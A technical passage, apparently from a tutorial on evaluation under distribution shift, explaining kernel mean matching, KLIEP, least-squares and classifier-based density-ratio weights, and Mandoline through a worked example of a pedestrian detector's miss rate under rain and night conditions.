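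$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} w_iw_j\,k(x_i,x_j) \;-\; \frac{2}{nN}\sum_{i,j} w_i\,k(x_i,z_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,l}k(z_j,z_l).$$

The last term does not contain the weights, so it has no effect on the solution. Write $K_{ij} = k(x_i,x_j)$ and $\kappa_i = \frac{n}{N}\sum_j k(x_i,z_j)$, and multiply the rest by $n^2/2$. The result is the program of Huang and colleagues:

$$\min_w\; \tfrac12 w^\top K w - \kappa^\top w \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le w_i\le B,\qquad \Big|\sum_{i=1}^n w_i - n\Big|\le n\epsilon.$$

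The objective is quadratic and convex and the constraints are linear, so standard software can find a global minimum.

The entry $\kappa_i$ is $n$ times the average similarity of test image $i$ to the operational sample. A large value favours a large weight. The kernel matrix $K$ holds the similarities among the test images and works against this, because heavy weights on many similar images make the first term large. Where no limit binds, the two balance, and for each image

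$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j w_j\,k(x_i,x_j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j k(x_i,z_j).$$

In words, the weighted test set is as crowded around image $i$ as the operational sample is.

If the kernel is 1 for two images from the same condition and 0 otherwise, the balance equation for a rainy-night image makes the total weight of the rainy-night images equal to 15% of 1,000, or 150. The 50 rainy-night images therefore have an average weight of 3, the same as from counting and dividing.

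The cap $B$ limits how much one case can count. The tolerance $\epsilon$ lets the average weight differ from 1, because the true density ratios rarely average exactly 1 over a finite test set. Huang and colleagues show that the standard deviation of that average is at most $B/(2\sqrt n)$ and recommend a tolerance on the order of $B/\sqrt n$.

### Weights that the kernel leaves open

Suppose that the engineer uses a linear kernel on the night and rain indicators. The squared distance is then

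$$(\text{weighted share of night} - 0.4)^2 + (\text{weighted share of rain} - 0.3)^2,$$

which is zero for every set of weights that meets the two totals. The estimate can therefore again land anywhere from 5.6% to 8.0%. Unlike raking, the 2006 program has no preference for weights close to 1, so the answer depends on where the software happens to stop.

A loose tolerance makes this worse. With $\epsilon$ close to 1, the solver can give rainy nights a total weight of 300, dry nights 100 and no weight to either kind of day. Dividing by $n$, as the program does, gives 40% night and 30% rain, a perfect match. But the weights add up to only 400, so when the engineer divides by their sum, the weighted test set consists entirely of night driving and the miss rate is 17%. At the other extreme, putting surplus weight on dry days lowers the miss rate to 3.8%. Under a linear kernel, dry-day images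 have similarity 0 to everything, so only the constraint on the sum limits their weights. Setting $\epsilon = 0$ forces the weights to sum to $n$.

Even the kernel that distinguishes all four conditions fixes only the total weight of each condition. The objective allows a solution in which the ten missed rainy-night images have weight 15 each and the other forty have weight zero, which would raise the estimate from 6.8% to 18.8%. The solver has no information about which images the detector missed, so it would produce this solution only by accident, but an evaluator should still rule it out. One remedy is to solve for a single weight shared by all images with the same features. Another is to add a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $K$, which makes the solution unique and gives identical images identical weights. *Adaptive Matching of Kernel Means* (Cheng and You, 2020) gives the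 resulting formula for the unconstrained case, $w = (K+\lambda I)^{-1}\kappa$. The formula needs no optimisation software, but the weights can be negative.

### The convergence bound at the published settings

Huang and colleagues bound the distance that remains when the weights are the true density ratios. If these never exceed $B$ and no feature list is longer than $R$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the distance is at most

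$$\Big(1+\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}\Big)\,R\,\sqrt{\frac{B^2}{n}+\frac1N}.$$

The bound does not depend explicitly on the number of input dimensions, which is encouraging for images. However, Huang and colleagues set $B = 1000$ and $\epsilon = (\sqrt n-1)/\sqrt n$ in their experiments. With 1,000 test cases, 4,000 operational cases, $R = 1$ (as for a Gaussian kernel) and 95% confidence, the bound is $3.7\times\sqrt{1000} \approx 118$. This is uninformative, because two unweighted kernel means can be at most $\sqrt2 \approx 1.4$ apart under this kernel. Reducing the bound to 0.1 with the same operational sample would take about 2.1 billion test cases.

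The engineer's true weights do not exceed 3, and the bound with $B = 3$ is 0.36. Under the four-condition kernel, the distance between the test set and operation is only 0.29 before any weighting, so the bound is too loose to show that weighting has brought the two closer together.

With 1,000 test images, a cap of 1,000 on each weight does not limit the solution, since one image could carry the entire weight of the test set. The published tolerance comes to 0.968, which lets the weights sum to anything from 32 to 1,968. An evaluator who keeps this tolerance has to use the self-normalised score, because the direct score would rise and fall with the sum. A tighter $\epsilon$ is better, because normalising the weights worsened the match under the linear kernel. For $B = 3$ and 1,000 images, the standard deviation of the average weight is below 0.05, so there is little need to set $\epsilon$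 higher than that.

### From a small distance to an accurate score

Let $m(x)$ be the expected loss on input $x$. If $m(x) = \langle h,\Phi(x)\rangle$ for some list of coefficients $h$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the error that comes from an imperfect match:

$$\Big|\frac1n\sum_i w_i\,m(x_i) - \frac1N\sum_j m(z_j)\Big| \le \lVert h\rVert\times\text{distance}.$$

For the four-condition kernel, $h$ holds the miss rates 2%, 6%, 8% and 20%, and its length is 22.4%. At the unweighted distance of 0.29, the error can be up to 6.5 percentage points; the raw score's actual error is 2.6. *Towards Representation Learning for Weighting Problems in Design-Based Causal Inference* (Clivio, Feller and Holmes, 2024) likewise describes the kernel distance as the largest possible bias when the outcome function belongs to the class that the kernel defines. Choosing a kernel therefore means making an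 assumption about the loss, even though the program does not use any losses. The standard formulation set out in that paper also penalises the squared size of the weights, which the 2006 program does not.

How fast the error shrinks depends on whether that assumption holds. In *Analysis of Kernel Mean Matching under Covariate Shift*, Yu and Szepesvári (2012) study the evaluator's problem of estimating the expected loss of fixed classifiers from labelled cases and an unlabelled sample, in order to rank them. If $m$ is exactly a weighted sum of the kernel's features, the error falls at the usual rate, so quadrupling the data halves it. They call this condition nearly impossible. Under a milder condition with a smoothness parameter $\theta$, the rate is $n^{-\theta/(2(\theta+2))}$, so at $\theta = 1$ halving the error takes 64 times as much data. If the kernel suits the loss badly, their bound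 on the error shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of the sample size, and halving the bound can require squaring the number of cases.

A second source of error is the noise in a weighted average. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) combines both sources in one bound for conformal prediction, which outputs sets of labels meant to contain the right one in, say, 90% of cases. Whether a set contains the right label is a 0-or-1 outcome, much like a miss. The bound is the sum of a multiple of the kernel distance, an allowance for an ill-suited kernel, and a noise term inversely proportional to the square root of the effective sample size. Its structure is more useful than its numbers. With the engineer's four weights, the effective sample size is about 724, and the noise term alone is 23 percentage points at 95% confidence.

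Cortes and colleagues asked a different question, whether a good match implies good weights. Let $\lambda_{\min}$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $K$, and let $G$ be the distance that remains under the true weights. For $\epsilon = 0$, they show in effect that

$$\frac1n\lVert\hat w - w\rVert_2 \le \frac{2G}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}},$$

where $\hat w$ is the solution of the program and $w$ the true density ratios. Two nearly identical test images bring $\lambda_{\min}$ close to zero, because weight can move from one to the other almost without changing the match. If the detector missed one and found the other, the score moves all the same. Their full theorem concerns models trained with the weights and involves the condition number of $K$, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, but this first step applies equally to testing. It is a worst case, and when similar images have similar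 losses, as under a smooth $m$, such exchanges do little harm.

### Choosing the kernel width

A Gaussian kernel works poorly when it is very narrow or very wide. If no two images are identical, a very narrow kernel (large $\sigma$) makes every image similar only to itself, so $K$ is the identity matrix and $\kappa$ is almost zero. The solver then makes all weights equal, and the self-normalised score is the raw 4.2%. With the published tolerance, each weight would be 0.032 and the direct score 0.13%. With a very wide kernel and weights that average 1, the squared distance is approximately $2\sigma$ times the squared gap between the ordinary averages of the inputs. The method therefore matches little beyond those averages and has the same ambiguity as a linear kernel.

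Without operational labels, the evaluator cannot check which width between these gives the best score. Cortes and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the width by cross-validation, because kernel mean matching produces no weights for cases held out of the optimization. Picking the width with the smallest remaining distance does not work, since widening the kernel makes any distance small. Huang and colleagues used the same width for the matching and the trained model, and suggested that separate widths might do better.

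de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Accurate Importance Weighting for Correcting Sample Bias*, turn the problem round. While the weights are adjusted to reduce the distance, their algorithm adjusts $\sigma$ to increase it, so that the kernel keeps exposing whatever mismatch remains. In their synthetic test, the error of a model trained with the weights rose slightly after about the first hundred steps, and they suspect that the sharper kernel had begun to fit accidents of the sample.

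### Cost and faster variants

Kernel mean matching has one unknown per test case, whereas entropy balancing has one per total, and it also needs the full kernel matrix. That matrix has a million entries for 1,000 images and ten billion for 100,000, which take up about 80 gigabytes at double precision. De Mathelin and colleagues ran the method on 15 public datasets with a limit of 500 seconds, and it did not finish in time on the seven largest, all with more than 50,000 cases.

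The paper's own variant trains a neural network to compute a weight from each input. Each training step computes the kernel distance on a batch of 256 cases, so it never needs the full kernel matrix, and datasets of up to half a million cases took at most 25 seconds. Because the weight depends only on the input, identical images get identical weights.

Cheng and You describe other shortcuts. Ensemble matching splits the operational sample into parts, solves the matching problem for each part and combines the answers. Their "global" version keeps only the operational cases most similar to the rest, and their adaptive version repeats a similar selection around random subsets and merges the results. Such selection is risky for a tester because the cases most similar to the rest are the ordinary ones, and dropping the others could remove the rainy nights that the weights are supposed to represent.

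### Experiments, 2006 to 2026

The early experiments tested whether the weights improved training. Huang and colleagues took 699 breast-cancer cases with nine features and deliberately made the training set unrepresentative by giving cases with a value above 5 on a chosen feature an 80% chance of inclusion and all other cases a 20% chance. A classifier trained with kernel mean matching weights consistently made fewer errors than an unweighted one, and did at least as well as one trained with the true sampling probabilities. The weights helped even when inclusion depended on the diagnosis, which violates the covariate shift assumption. The method was the most accurate of the three in 13 of 23 benchmark experiments, though Huang and colleagues reported no gain on the smaller datasets.

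These figures are errors of trained models, so they do not measure how close a weighted score comes to the true error of a fixed system. Later training experiments were also less favourable. Cortes and colleagues kept $B = 1000$ but set $\epsilon = 0$, and the weighted model did worse than the unweighted one on four of nine datasets. One of the four was the California housing data, on which the 2006 experiment had found a large gain with a different biased sample and kernel. Weights obtained by simple counting within the leaves of a decision tree gave a better model than no weighting on all nine. In tests by de Mathelin and colleagues, kernel mean matching cut the error to 0.3 times the unweighted figure on one dataset and multiplied it by eight on another.

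In *Kernel mean matching enhances risk estimation under spatial distribution shifts*, Serov, Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev (2026) compare four ways of estimating a model's error in a new region: no weights, density-ratio weights, classifier-based weights and kernel mean matching. They favour kernel mean matching and report that classifier-based weights often give miscalibrated estimates. On benchmarks for predicting molecular properties, Laghuvarapu and colleagues (2026) found that kernel weights cut the gap between nominal and actual coverage by more than half relative to existing methods.

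*Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (Zaytsev, Koldasbayeva and Serov, 2026) provides the most direct test of how far to trust such a score. Test cases often come in runs, like successive frames from one drive, and a run contains less information than the same number of independent cases. If the correlation between losses $k$ frames apart were $0.9^k$, 1,000 frames would estimate the average loss about as precisely as 53 independent images. Zaytsev and colleagues estimate this reduction in information from the labelled data and widen the confidence interval accordingly.

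One study froze a random-forest model for each of three monitoring tasks and counted how often a nominal 95% interval around the weighted score contained the model's measured error.

| Task | No weights | Kernel weights, ordinary interval | Kernel weights, widened interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-particle pollution, later years | 85% | 90% | 94% |
| Ozone, other stations | 43% | 74% | 88% |
| Weather, other stations | 15% | 50% | 71% |

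Weighting helped in every task, and so did allowing for dependence, but on the weather data the interval still missed the true value in almost three cases out of ten. Widening the interval allows for noise but does not remove bias from poor coverage of the inputs or from outcomes that differ between stations. The theoretical bound derived by Zaytsev and colleagues guarantees coverage, but in simulations it extended more than 5 either side of the estimate, for a loss that lies between 0 and 1. They leave a data-driven choice of kernel width and cap to future work. Their method already measures how quickly the loss varies with the input, which is a natural starting point for choosing a kernel that suits the loss.

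## Weights from an estimated density ratio

Kernel mean matching gives the engineer weights for only the 1,000 test images. If 200 new test images arrive, the engineer has to solve the optimization problem again to weight them. Direct density-ratio estimation uses the same two sets of inputs but fits a function $\hat w(x)$ that estimates $q(x)/p(x)$. This function gives a weight to any image, so the engineer can apply it to new images and check it on images left out of the fit.

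Like kernel mean matching, these methods avoid estimating $p$ and $q$ separately. *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* (2025) uses density-ratio estimation to reweight samples from private agencies for Japanese labour statistics. Most of the original papers on these methods concern training, so they call the labelled set the training set and the operational sample the test set.

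### KLIEP

Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, proposed the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, or KLIEP ("importance" is another name for the density ratio). Multiplying the test density by $\hat w$ gives an estimate of the operational density, $\hat w(x)\,p(x)$. KLIEP chooses the $\hat w$ that brings this estimate closest to $q$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence:

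$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,\hat w p) = E_Q\!\left[\log\frac{q(X)}{p(X)}\right] - E_Q[\log \hat w(X)].$$

The first term does not depend on $\hat w$, so the task is to make the average of $\log\hat w$ over the operational sample as large as possible. Because $\hat w p$ has to be a probability density, $\hat w$ must also average 1 over the test set. With $\hat w(x) = \sum_l \beta_l\psi_l(x)$, where the basis functions $\psi_l$ are non-negative, the program is

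$$\max_{\beta\ge 0}\;\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N \log \hat w(z_j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat w(x_i) = 1.$$

The objective is concave, so any local maximum is global. Sugiyama and colleagues use Gaussian kernels centred on operational inputs as basis functions, because the ratio tends to be large where operational cases are common and the estimate needs the most detail there.

If the engineer uses one yes-or-no basis function for each of the four conditions, Lagrange's method gives each condition a weight equal to its operational share divided by its test share. These are the same weights as before: 0.64, 1.5, 1.67 and 3. The average log weight over the operational sample is 0.154, compared with 0 for equal weights.

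The engineer also uses this average to choose the kernel width. The engineer splits the operational sample into, say, five parts. For each candidate width, the engineer fits $\hat w$ on four parts and computes the average log weight on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been held out once. The engineer then keeps the width with the highest average across the parts. Sugiyama and colleagues stress that this procedure splits only the operational inputs, which are usually plentiful, and leaves the smaller labelled set whole.

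### The log-linear version is entropy balancing

Tsuboi, Kashima and colleagues (2009), in *Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Large-scale Covariate Shift Adaptation*, replaced the sum of basis functions with an exponential:

$$\hat w(x) = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top\varphi(x))}{\frac1n\sum_{i}\exp(\theta^\top\varphi(x_i))}.$$

This function is always positive and averages 1 over the test set, so the program no longer needs constraints. Substituting it into KLIEP's objective gives

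$$\max_\theta\;\; \theta^\top\Big(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\varphi(z_j)\Big) - \log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\exp(\theta^\top\varphi(x_i))\Big).$$

The bracket in the first term is $m_Q$, the operational average of the matching features. The objective is therefore $-J(\theta)$, where $J$ is the function that entropy balancing minimises in its dual problem. The two methods have the same solution, so each test case gets the same weight under both.

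Entropy balancing, though, finds the weights closest to equal among all those that meet the totals, while log-linear KLIEP finds the distribution closest to the one in operation among all those with exponential weights. The KLIEP weights also meet the totals, without being explicitly required to.

The equivalence also has practical uses. The operational sample enters the objective only through its average features, so Tsuboi and colleagues scan the sample once, and the main computation then takes the same time for a thousand operational cases as for a million. The held-out score can also be computed from averages alone, so if a fleet operator publishes weekly totals but no images, the weights can still be fitted on some weeks and checked on others.

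### Least-squares importance fitting

Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, measure the error of the weights by squared distance, averaged over the test distribution:

$$\tfrac12E_P\big[(\hat w(X)-w(X))^2\big] = \tfrac12E_P[\hat w(X)^2] - E_Q[\hat w(X)] + \text{constant}.$$

The middle term was originally $E_P[\hat w(X)\,w(X)]$. Since $w = q/p$, it equals $E_Q[\hat w(X)]$, which the engineer can estimate without knowing $w$. For $\hat w(x) = \beta^\top\psi(x)$, define

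$$H = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \psi(x_i)\psi(x_i)^\top,\qquad h = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\psi(z_j).$$

The matrix $H$ comes from the test set and the vector $h$ from the operational sample. Adding a penalty on large coefficients gives the problem and its solution:

$$\min_\beta\;\tfrac12\beta^\top H\beta - h^\top\beta + \tfrac\lambda2\beta^\top\beta,\qquad \hat\beta = (H+\lambda I)^{-1}h.$$

This is unconstrained least-squares importance fitting, or uLSIF. A first version required $\beta\ge0$ and traced the solution over all values of $\lambda$, but numerical errors built up as it did so. The unconstrained version solves one system of linear equations and then sets any negative coefficients to zero. Kanamori and colleagues normally use at most 100 kernels, so the system stays small however many images there are.

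When $\lambda = 0$ and the basis functions include a constant, solving $H\beta = h$ makes the weighted test averages of $\psi$ equal the operational averages, with weights that are linear in $\psi$. Before the step that removes negative coefficients, these are the calibration weights that survey statisticians use under squared distance.

The penalty most affects conditions that are rare in the test set. With the four condition indicators, each weight is $q_g/(p_g+\lambda)$. Setting $\lambda = 0.05$ reduces the weight of a dry day only from 0.64 to 0.60, but halves that of a rainy night from 3 to 1.5. The self-normalised estimate of the miss rate falls from 6.8% to 5.7%. The direct estimate falls further, to 4.4%, because the weights now average 0.78 instead of 1.

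To choose the kernel width and $\lambda$, Kanamori and colleagues leave out one test input and one operational input at a time, fit $\hat w$ to the rest, and compute $\tfrac12\hat w^2$ on the left-out test input minus $\hat w$ on the left-out operational input. A formula gives the average over all these fits with about as much computation as a single fit. In a one-dimensional example with 200 labelled and 1,000 operational inputs, narrow kernels made the weight function's peak too sharp and wide ones flattened it. The width with the best held-out score was in between, and its weight function followed the true ratio reasonably well.

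### A classifier that separates test from operation

The third method turns the problem into ordinary classification. The engineer labels every test image 0 and every operational image 1, pools them, and trains a classifier to estimate the probability $c(x)$ that an image comes from operation. These labels record only where an image came from, so nobody has to find the pedestrians in the operational images. In the pool, images like $x$ occur in proportion to $N q(x)$ from operation and $n p(x)$ from the test set. Hence

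$$\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)} = \frac{N\,q(x)}{n\,p(x)},\qquad \hat w(x) = \frac nN\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}.$$

Suppose the engineer draws an operational sample of 1,000 images, of which 150 show rainy nights. The test set has 50 such images. A classifier whose only input is the condition should give a rainy-night image a probability of 150/200 = 0.75 of being operational. The odds are 0.75/0.25 = 3, which is the correct weight. The factor $n/N$ is 1 here, but it would be 1/4 with all 4,000 operational images.

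Logistic regression, the simplest such classifier, also gives exponential weights, but it does not match the operational averages exactly. It produces a weighted test set with 40.6% night and 30.7% rain, and a miss rate of 7.0%, when fitted to night and rain with 1,000 images from each source. Raking matches both averages exactly and gives a miss rate of 6.9%. The advantage of the classifier approach is that it works with any model that outputs probabilities, such as boosted trees or a neural network.

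Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori place these methods in one framework based on Bregman divergences, a family of measures of error that includes squared distance. Each method minimises the sum of an average over test inputs and an average over operational inputs. For samples of equal size, the terms are:

| Method | Averaged over test inputs | Averaged over operational inputs |
|---|---|---|
| KLIEP | $\hat w$ | $-\log\hat w$ |
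| Least squares | $\tfrac12\hat w^2$ | $-\hat w$ |
| Classifier | $\log(1+\hat w)$ | $\log(1+1/\hat w)$ |

Minimising the KLIEP row without a constraint also makes the weights average 1. The middle column shows how strongly each method penalises a large weight on a test image that should have a small one. The penalty for a weight of 100 is 5,000 under least squares, 100 under KLIEP and 4.6 for the classifier.

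### Good classifiers with bad odds

The weights depend on the classifier's exact probabilities, while its accuracy depends only on whether each probability falls on the right side of one half. Odds also rise steeply as the probability approaches 1, so probabilities of 0.75, 0.90 and 0.99 correspond to odds of 3, 9 and 99. Suppose an overconfident classifier gives rainy-night images a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.75 and gives correct probabilities for the other conditions. It classifies the images as before, but the estimated miss rate becomes 9.8%.

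| Weights | Log loss per image | Squared-error score | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.693 | −0.50 | 4.2% |
| Correct | 0.658 | −0.69 | 6.8% |
| Rainy nights at 9 | 0.667 | 0.21 | 9.8% |

Lower is better for both scores. The overconfident weights score much better than equal weights on log loss, the usual criterion for training such classifiers, but much worse on squared error. The miss rates here agree with the squared-error score, since 9.8% is further from 6.8% than the raw 4.2% is. An engineer who trains a classifier can still compare candidates by the squared-error score on held-out images, because it applies to any weight function. Another quick check is the average weight, which should be within a few hundredths of 1 but is 1.3 for the overconfident classifier.

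The usual fix is to calibrate the classifier. The engineer groups held-out images by predicted probability and replaces each prediction with the share of its group that came from operation. Of the images predicted at 0.90, 75% would come from operation, so their weight would return to 3. But calibration alone does not make the weights useful. A classifier that gives every image a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on two samples of equal size, and its weights are all 1. In general, calibrated odds are the density ratio of the classifier's output, so the weighted score is correct if images with the same output have the same miss rate in test and operation.

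### When the classifier is almost perfect

In the pedestrian example, the best possible classifier on light and rain labels dry daytime images "test" and all others "operation". It is right for 1,250 of the 2,000 images, or 62.5%. An accuracy of 99% would be a problem, because hardly any test images would resemble operational ones. Suppose the classifier gives 990 of the test images a 0.001 probability of being operational and the other ten a probability of 0.5. Those ten images carry 91% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is about 12.

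The difference sometimes matters to the detector, as when operation includes snow and the test set has none, but not always. Chen and colleagues construct a case with two inputs, of which the second always lies between 0 and 1 in the labelled data and between −1 and 0 in the target data. The loss does not depend on the second input, yet the density ratio is zero for every labelled case, so the direct estimate is zero however bad the model is. A new camera could cause the same problem if it left a faint pattern in every operational image and the detector ignored that pattern. Weighting on the first input alone solves the problem in the example, but the engineer cannot tell from the classifier's accuracy whether the difference it has found matters to the detector.

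Held-out scores do not reveal the problem either, because under all three methods the best achievable score improves as the two samples become easier to separate. If KLIEP uses an indicator for snow and the test set contains no snow, the score has no upper limit, because the constraint involves only test images and so does not limit the weight of snow.

### What held-out selection leaves open

A held-out score can rank several fits to the same data, but it does not measure how close the best one is to the true ratio. The squared-error score, for example, omits a constant that depends on the unknown ratio. The scores also give no extra weight to the differences between the samples that affect the miss rate.

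An evaluator cannot use the final performance estimate to choose between sets of weights. Sugiyama and colleagues explain that this would be circular, because without operational labels an unbiased estimate of performance already requires the correct weights. An evaluator who compares the weighted scores first can also pick the kernel width that makes the system look best. Fixing the selection rule before computing any losses prevents this.

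Chen and colleagues also split the labelled set, fitting the weight function on one part and computing the weighted score on the other. Kernel mean matching has no held-out score, so de Mathelin and colleagues chose the kernel width using the linear discrepancy, a separate measure of the difference between the weighted and target data.

### The relative density ratio

Density ratios can be unbounded even when the two distributions look similar. If a feature has a normal distribution in both and its mean differs by half a standard deviation, the ratio grows without limit in one tail. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, therefore compare $q$ with a mixture of the two densities:

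$$w_\alpha(x) = \frac{q(x)}{\alpha\,q(x)+(1-\alpha)\,p(x)} = \frac{w(x)}{\alpha\,w(x)+1-\alpha}.$$

For $\alpha$ above zero, this relative density ratio never exceeds $1/\alpha$. To estimate it, the least-squares method changes only $H$, which becomes the average of $\psi\psi^\top$ over both samples, with weight $\alpha$ on the operational one and $1-\alpha$ on the test set. At $\alpha=0$ the method is uLSIF. Yamada and colleagues show that the largest value of the ratio governs how fast their estimates converge, which favours a larger $\alpha$.

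They aimed to measure how far apart two distributions are. In a weighted test score, the bound introduces bias because $w_\alpha$ pulls every weight towards 1. The table gives self-normalised estimates for the engineer's 1,000 images, calculated as if the weights were known.

| $\alpha$ | Weight of a rainy night | Effective sample size | Standard error | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 724 | 1.1 points | 6.8% |
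| 0.1 | 2.5 | 786 | 1.0 points | 6.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 941 | 0.8 points | 5.2% |
| 1 (raw score) | 1 | 1,000 | 0.6 points | 4.2% |

At $\alpha = 0.1$ the gain in precision roughly offsets the added bias. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the bias is 1.6 points, far more than the gain, and collecting more test images would not reduce it. Cross-validation can choose the kernel width for a given $\alpha$, but its scores are not comparable across values of $\alpha$ because each value defines a different function to estimate.

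The relative ratio adds no bias when the labelled cases are drawn from the mixture, because it is then the correct weight. If the engineer labels 100 operational images and adds them to the 1,000 test images, a fraction $\alpha = 1/11$ of the labelled cases comes from operation. Weighting the combined set by $w_\alpha$ then gives an unbiased estimate under covariate shift, and no weight can exceed $1/\alpha = 11$.

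### High-dimensional inputs

Estimating the ratio is much harder on whole images than on four conditions, and the variance of the true ratios also tends to grow with the number of dimensions. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*, use the relative ratio to keep weights bounded but still report that weights are difficult to estimate for images or with neural networks. They therefore alternate between estimating the weights and training the classifier that uses them, with a shared network that extracts features. Compared with the same training without weights, this raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points on six image tasks and did not help on a health survey with 142 features. The alternating scheme does not apply directly to evaluation, because the system being tested is fixed.

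*Two-sample comparison through additive tree models for density ratios* (2025) estimates the log ratio with many small decision trees and, in its Bayesian version, gives an interval for each estimate. It compares this method with KLIEP, uLSIF and a boosted classifier with and without calibration. In some 20-dimensional settings, the intervals contained the true log ratio less often than they should, but they seldom indicated that a case was more common in one sample when it was more common in the other.

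An estimated density ratio that is correctly above or below 1 is enough to show where two samples differ, but an accurate weighted score also requires the ratio to be the right size. For example, weights of 2 and 6 for rainy-night images both correctly show that these images are too rare in the test set. If the other weights are correct, a weight of 2 gives a miss rate of 6.1%, while a weight of 6 gives 8.5%.

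*Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) takes an older statistical idea, searching high-dimensional data for a few informative directions, and applies it to this problem. Such an approach works best when the two distributions differ along only a few directions. Chen and colleagues note that earlier methods for reducing dimension generally assumed a linear subspace, in which each direction is a weighted sum of the raw inputs. For the engineer's images, the raw inputs are pixel values, and no weighted sum of pixels is likely to separate rain from dry weather.

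## Choosing which features to match

The methods described so far take the matching features, or a kernel that implies them, as given. The engineer chose light and rain, but the vehicle records also contain speed, road type, camera model and many other features.

Leaving out a feature biases the estimate if errors depend on that feature and its mix differs between test and operation. If the engineer matches light alone, the estimated miss rate is 5.9% instead of 6.8%, because the weighted test set still has too little rain. Adding a feature unrelated to errors makes the estimate noisier. Suppose a new camera took 10% of the test images but takes 90% of the operational ones, in all weathers, and the detector works equally well with both cameras. Matching the camera as well as light and rain still gives 6.8% on average. However, it multiplies the weight of every new-camera image by 9, which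 cuts the effective sample size from 724 to 89 and raises the standard error from 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points.

### The bias from a missing feature

Clivio and colleagues derive an exact expression for the bias from an incomplete set of features. They study causal inference, where researchers reweight the outcomes of one group to stand in for another, but the result also holds for test scores if the loss replaces the outcome. Let $m(x)$ be the expected loss on input $x$ and $w(x)$ the density ratio. Let $m_\varphi$ and $w_\varphi$ be their averages over all test cases with the same matching features $\varphi$. Under covariate shift, with $w_\varphi$ as the weights,

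$$\text{weighted score} - \text{true score} = E_P\big[(m_\varphi(X)-m(X))\,(w(X)-w_\varphi(X))\big].$$

The first factor is the part of the loss that the matching features do not explain, and the second is the part of the shift that they do not explain. Bias arises only when these two parts are related. When the engineer matches light alone, the bias of −0.9 points is the sum of −0.45 from rainy nights, −0.26 from rainy days, −0.15 from dry nights and −0.04 from dry days. Leaving out the camera adds no bias because the miss rate does not depend on it.

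The engineer can estimate both factors for any recorded feature from the test labels and the operational inputs. But the engineer cannot apply the formula to a feature that nobody recorded, such as the distance to the pedestrian.

### Mandoline's four kinds of property

Mandoline, the evaluation method of Chen and colleagues, asks the tester to name the relevant features. It starts by sorting the properties of an input into four groups:

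| Group | Mix differs in operation | Affects errors | In the pedestrian example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g$: identified by the tester | Yes | Yes | Light, rain |
| $h$: missed by the tester | Yes | Yes | Distance to the pedestrian |
| $a$: irrelevant | Yes | No | Camera model |
| $b$: stable | No | Possibly | Colour of the pedestrian's coat |

Chen and colleagues prove that weights based on $g$ and $h$ alone give the correct expected loss, so the tester can ignore $a$ and $b$. In their example from the previous section, the irrelevant input that drove every weight to zero belongs to $a$, so leaving it out solves the problem. The proof requires the test set to cover the values of $g$ found in operation, but not those of $a$.

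A tester can always sort properties this way, because they can put the whole input into $h$. The sorting therefore guarantees nothing until the tester can argue that little remains in $h$.

The tester describes $g$ by writing slicing functions, short yes-or-no rules that each pick out a slice of the data. In sentiment analysis, a rule might pick out reviews containing the word "not". Existing metadata can also define slices. Mandoline then fits log-linear KLIEP to the slices and to any pairs of slices that the tester marks as related. Log-linear KLIEP gives the same weights as entropy balancing.

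Two simulations compared Mandoline with a logistic classifier that used all the inputs. In one, every operational case carried an irrelevant marker, but only a small share of the labelled cases did. As that share shrank, the classifier's weights gave a worse estimate than the raw score, while Mandoline's error was 1% of the raw score's. In the other, the classifier had 1,000 labelled cases and a growing number of random inputs. Once there were about as many random inputs as labelled cases, its estimate was no better than the raw score, while Mandoline's error was about 6% of the raw score's. Mandoline had an advantage in both simulations because it received only the relevant slice.

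Chen and colleagues prove an error bound that contains a bias term for $h$. This term adds up how much the mix of missed properties differs between test and operation within each combination of slices, and more data cannot reduce it. If the engineer matches light alone, the term is 25 percentage points, while the actual bias is 0.9. The term is larger because it allows for a detector whose errors depend entirely on rain. The bound also has a term for mistakes in the slices and a noise term that grows with the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled cases.

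### When the slicing rules make mistakes

Suppose the engineer has no weather records and infers rain from the windscreen wipers. The wipers are on in 90% of rainy images and 5% of dry ones, both in testing and in operation. Matching the true share of rain, and ignoring light, would give a miss rate of 5.3%. Matching the share of images with the wipers on gives 4.9%, because some of the images that gain weight are dry.

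Mandoline lets the tester correct for rules that misjudge whether an image has a property, such as rain. For each rule, the tester supplies the probability that the property is present given the rule's output, separately for the test set and for operation. The method uses these probabilities to estimate one weight for rainy images and another for dry ones. It then gives each test image an average of the two, weighted by the probabilities that the image is rainy or dry.

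In the wiper example, an image with the wipers on has a weight of 1.72 with or without this correction, so the estimate stays at 4.9%. The correction helps if the rule makes different mistakes in the two settings. If the wipers were on in only 60% of rainy images in operation, matching the wipers directly would give 4.4%, and the correction would bring the estimate back to 4.9%. It cannot raise the estimate to 5.3%, because the probabilities do not show which of the images with the wipers on are dry.

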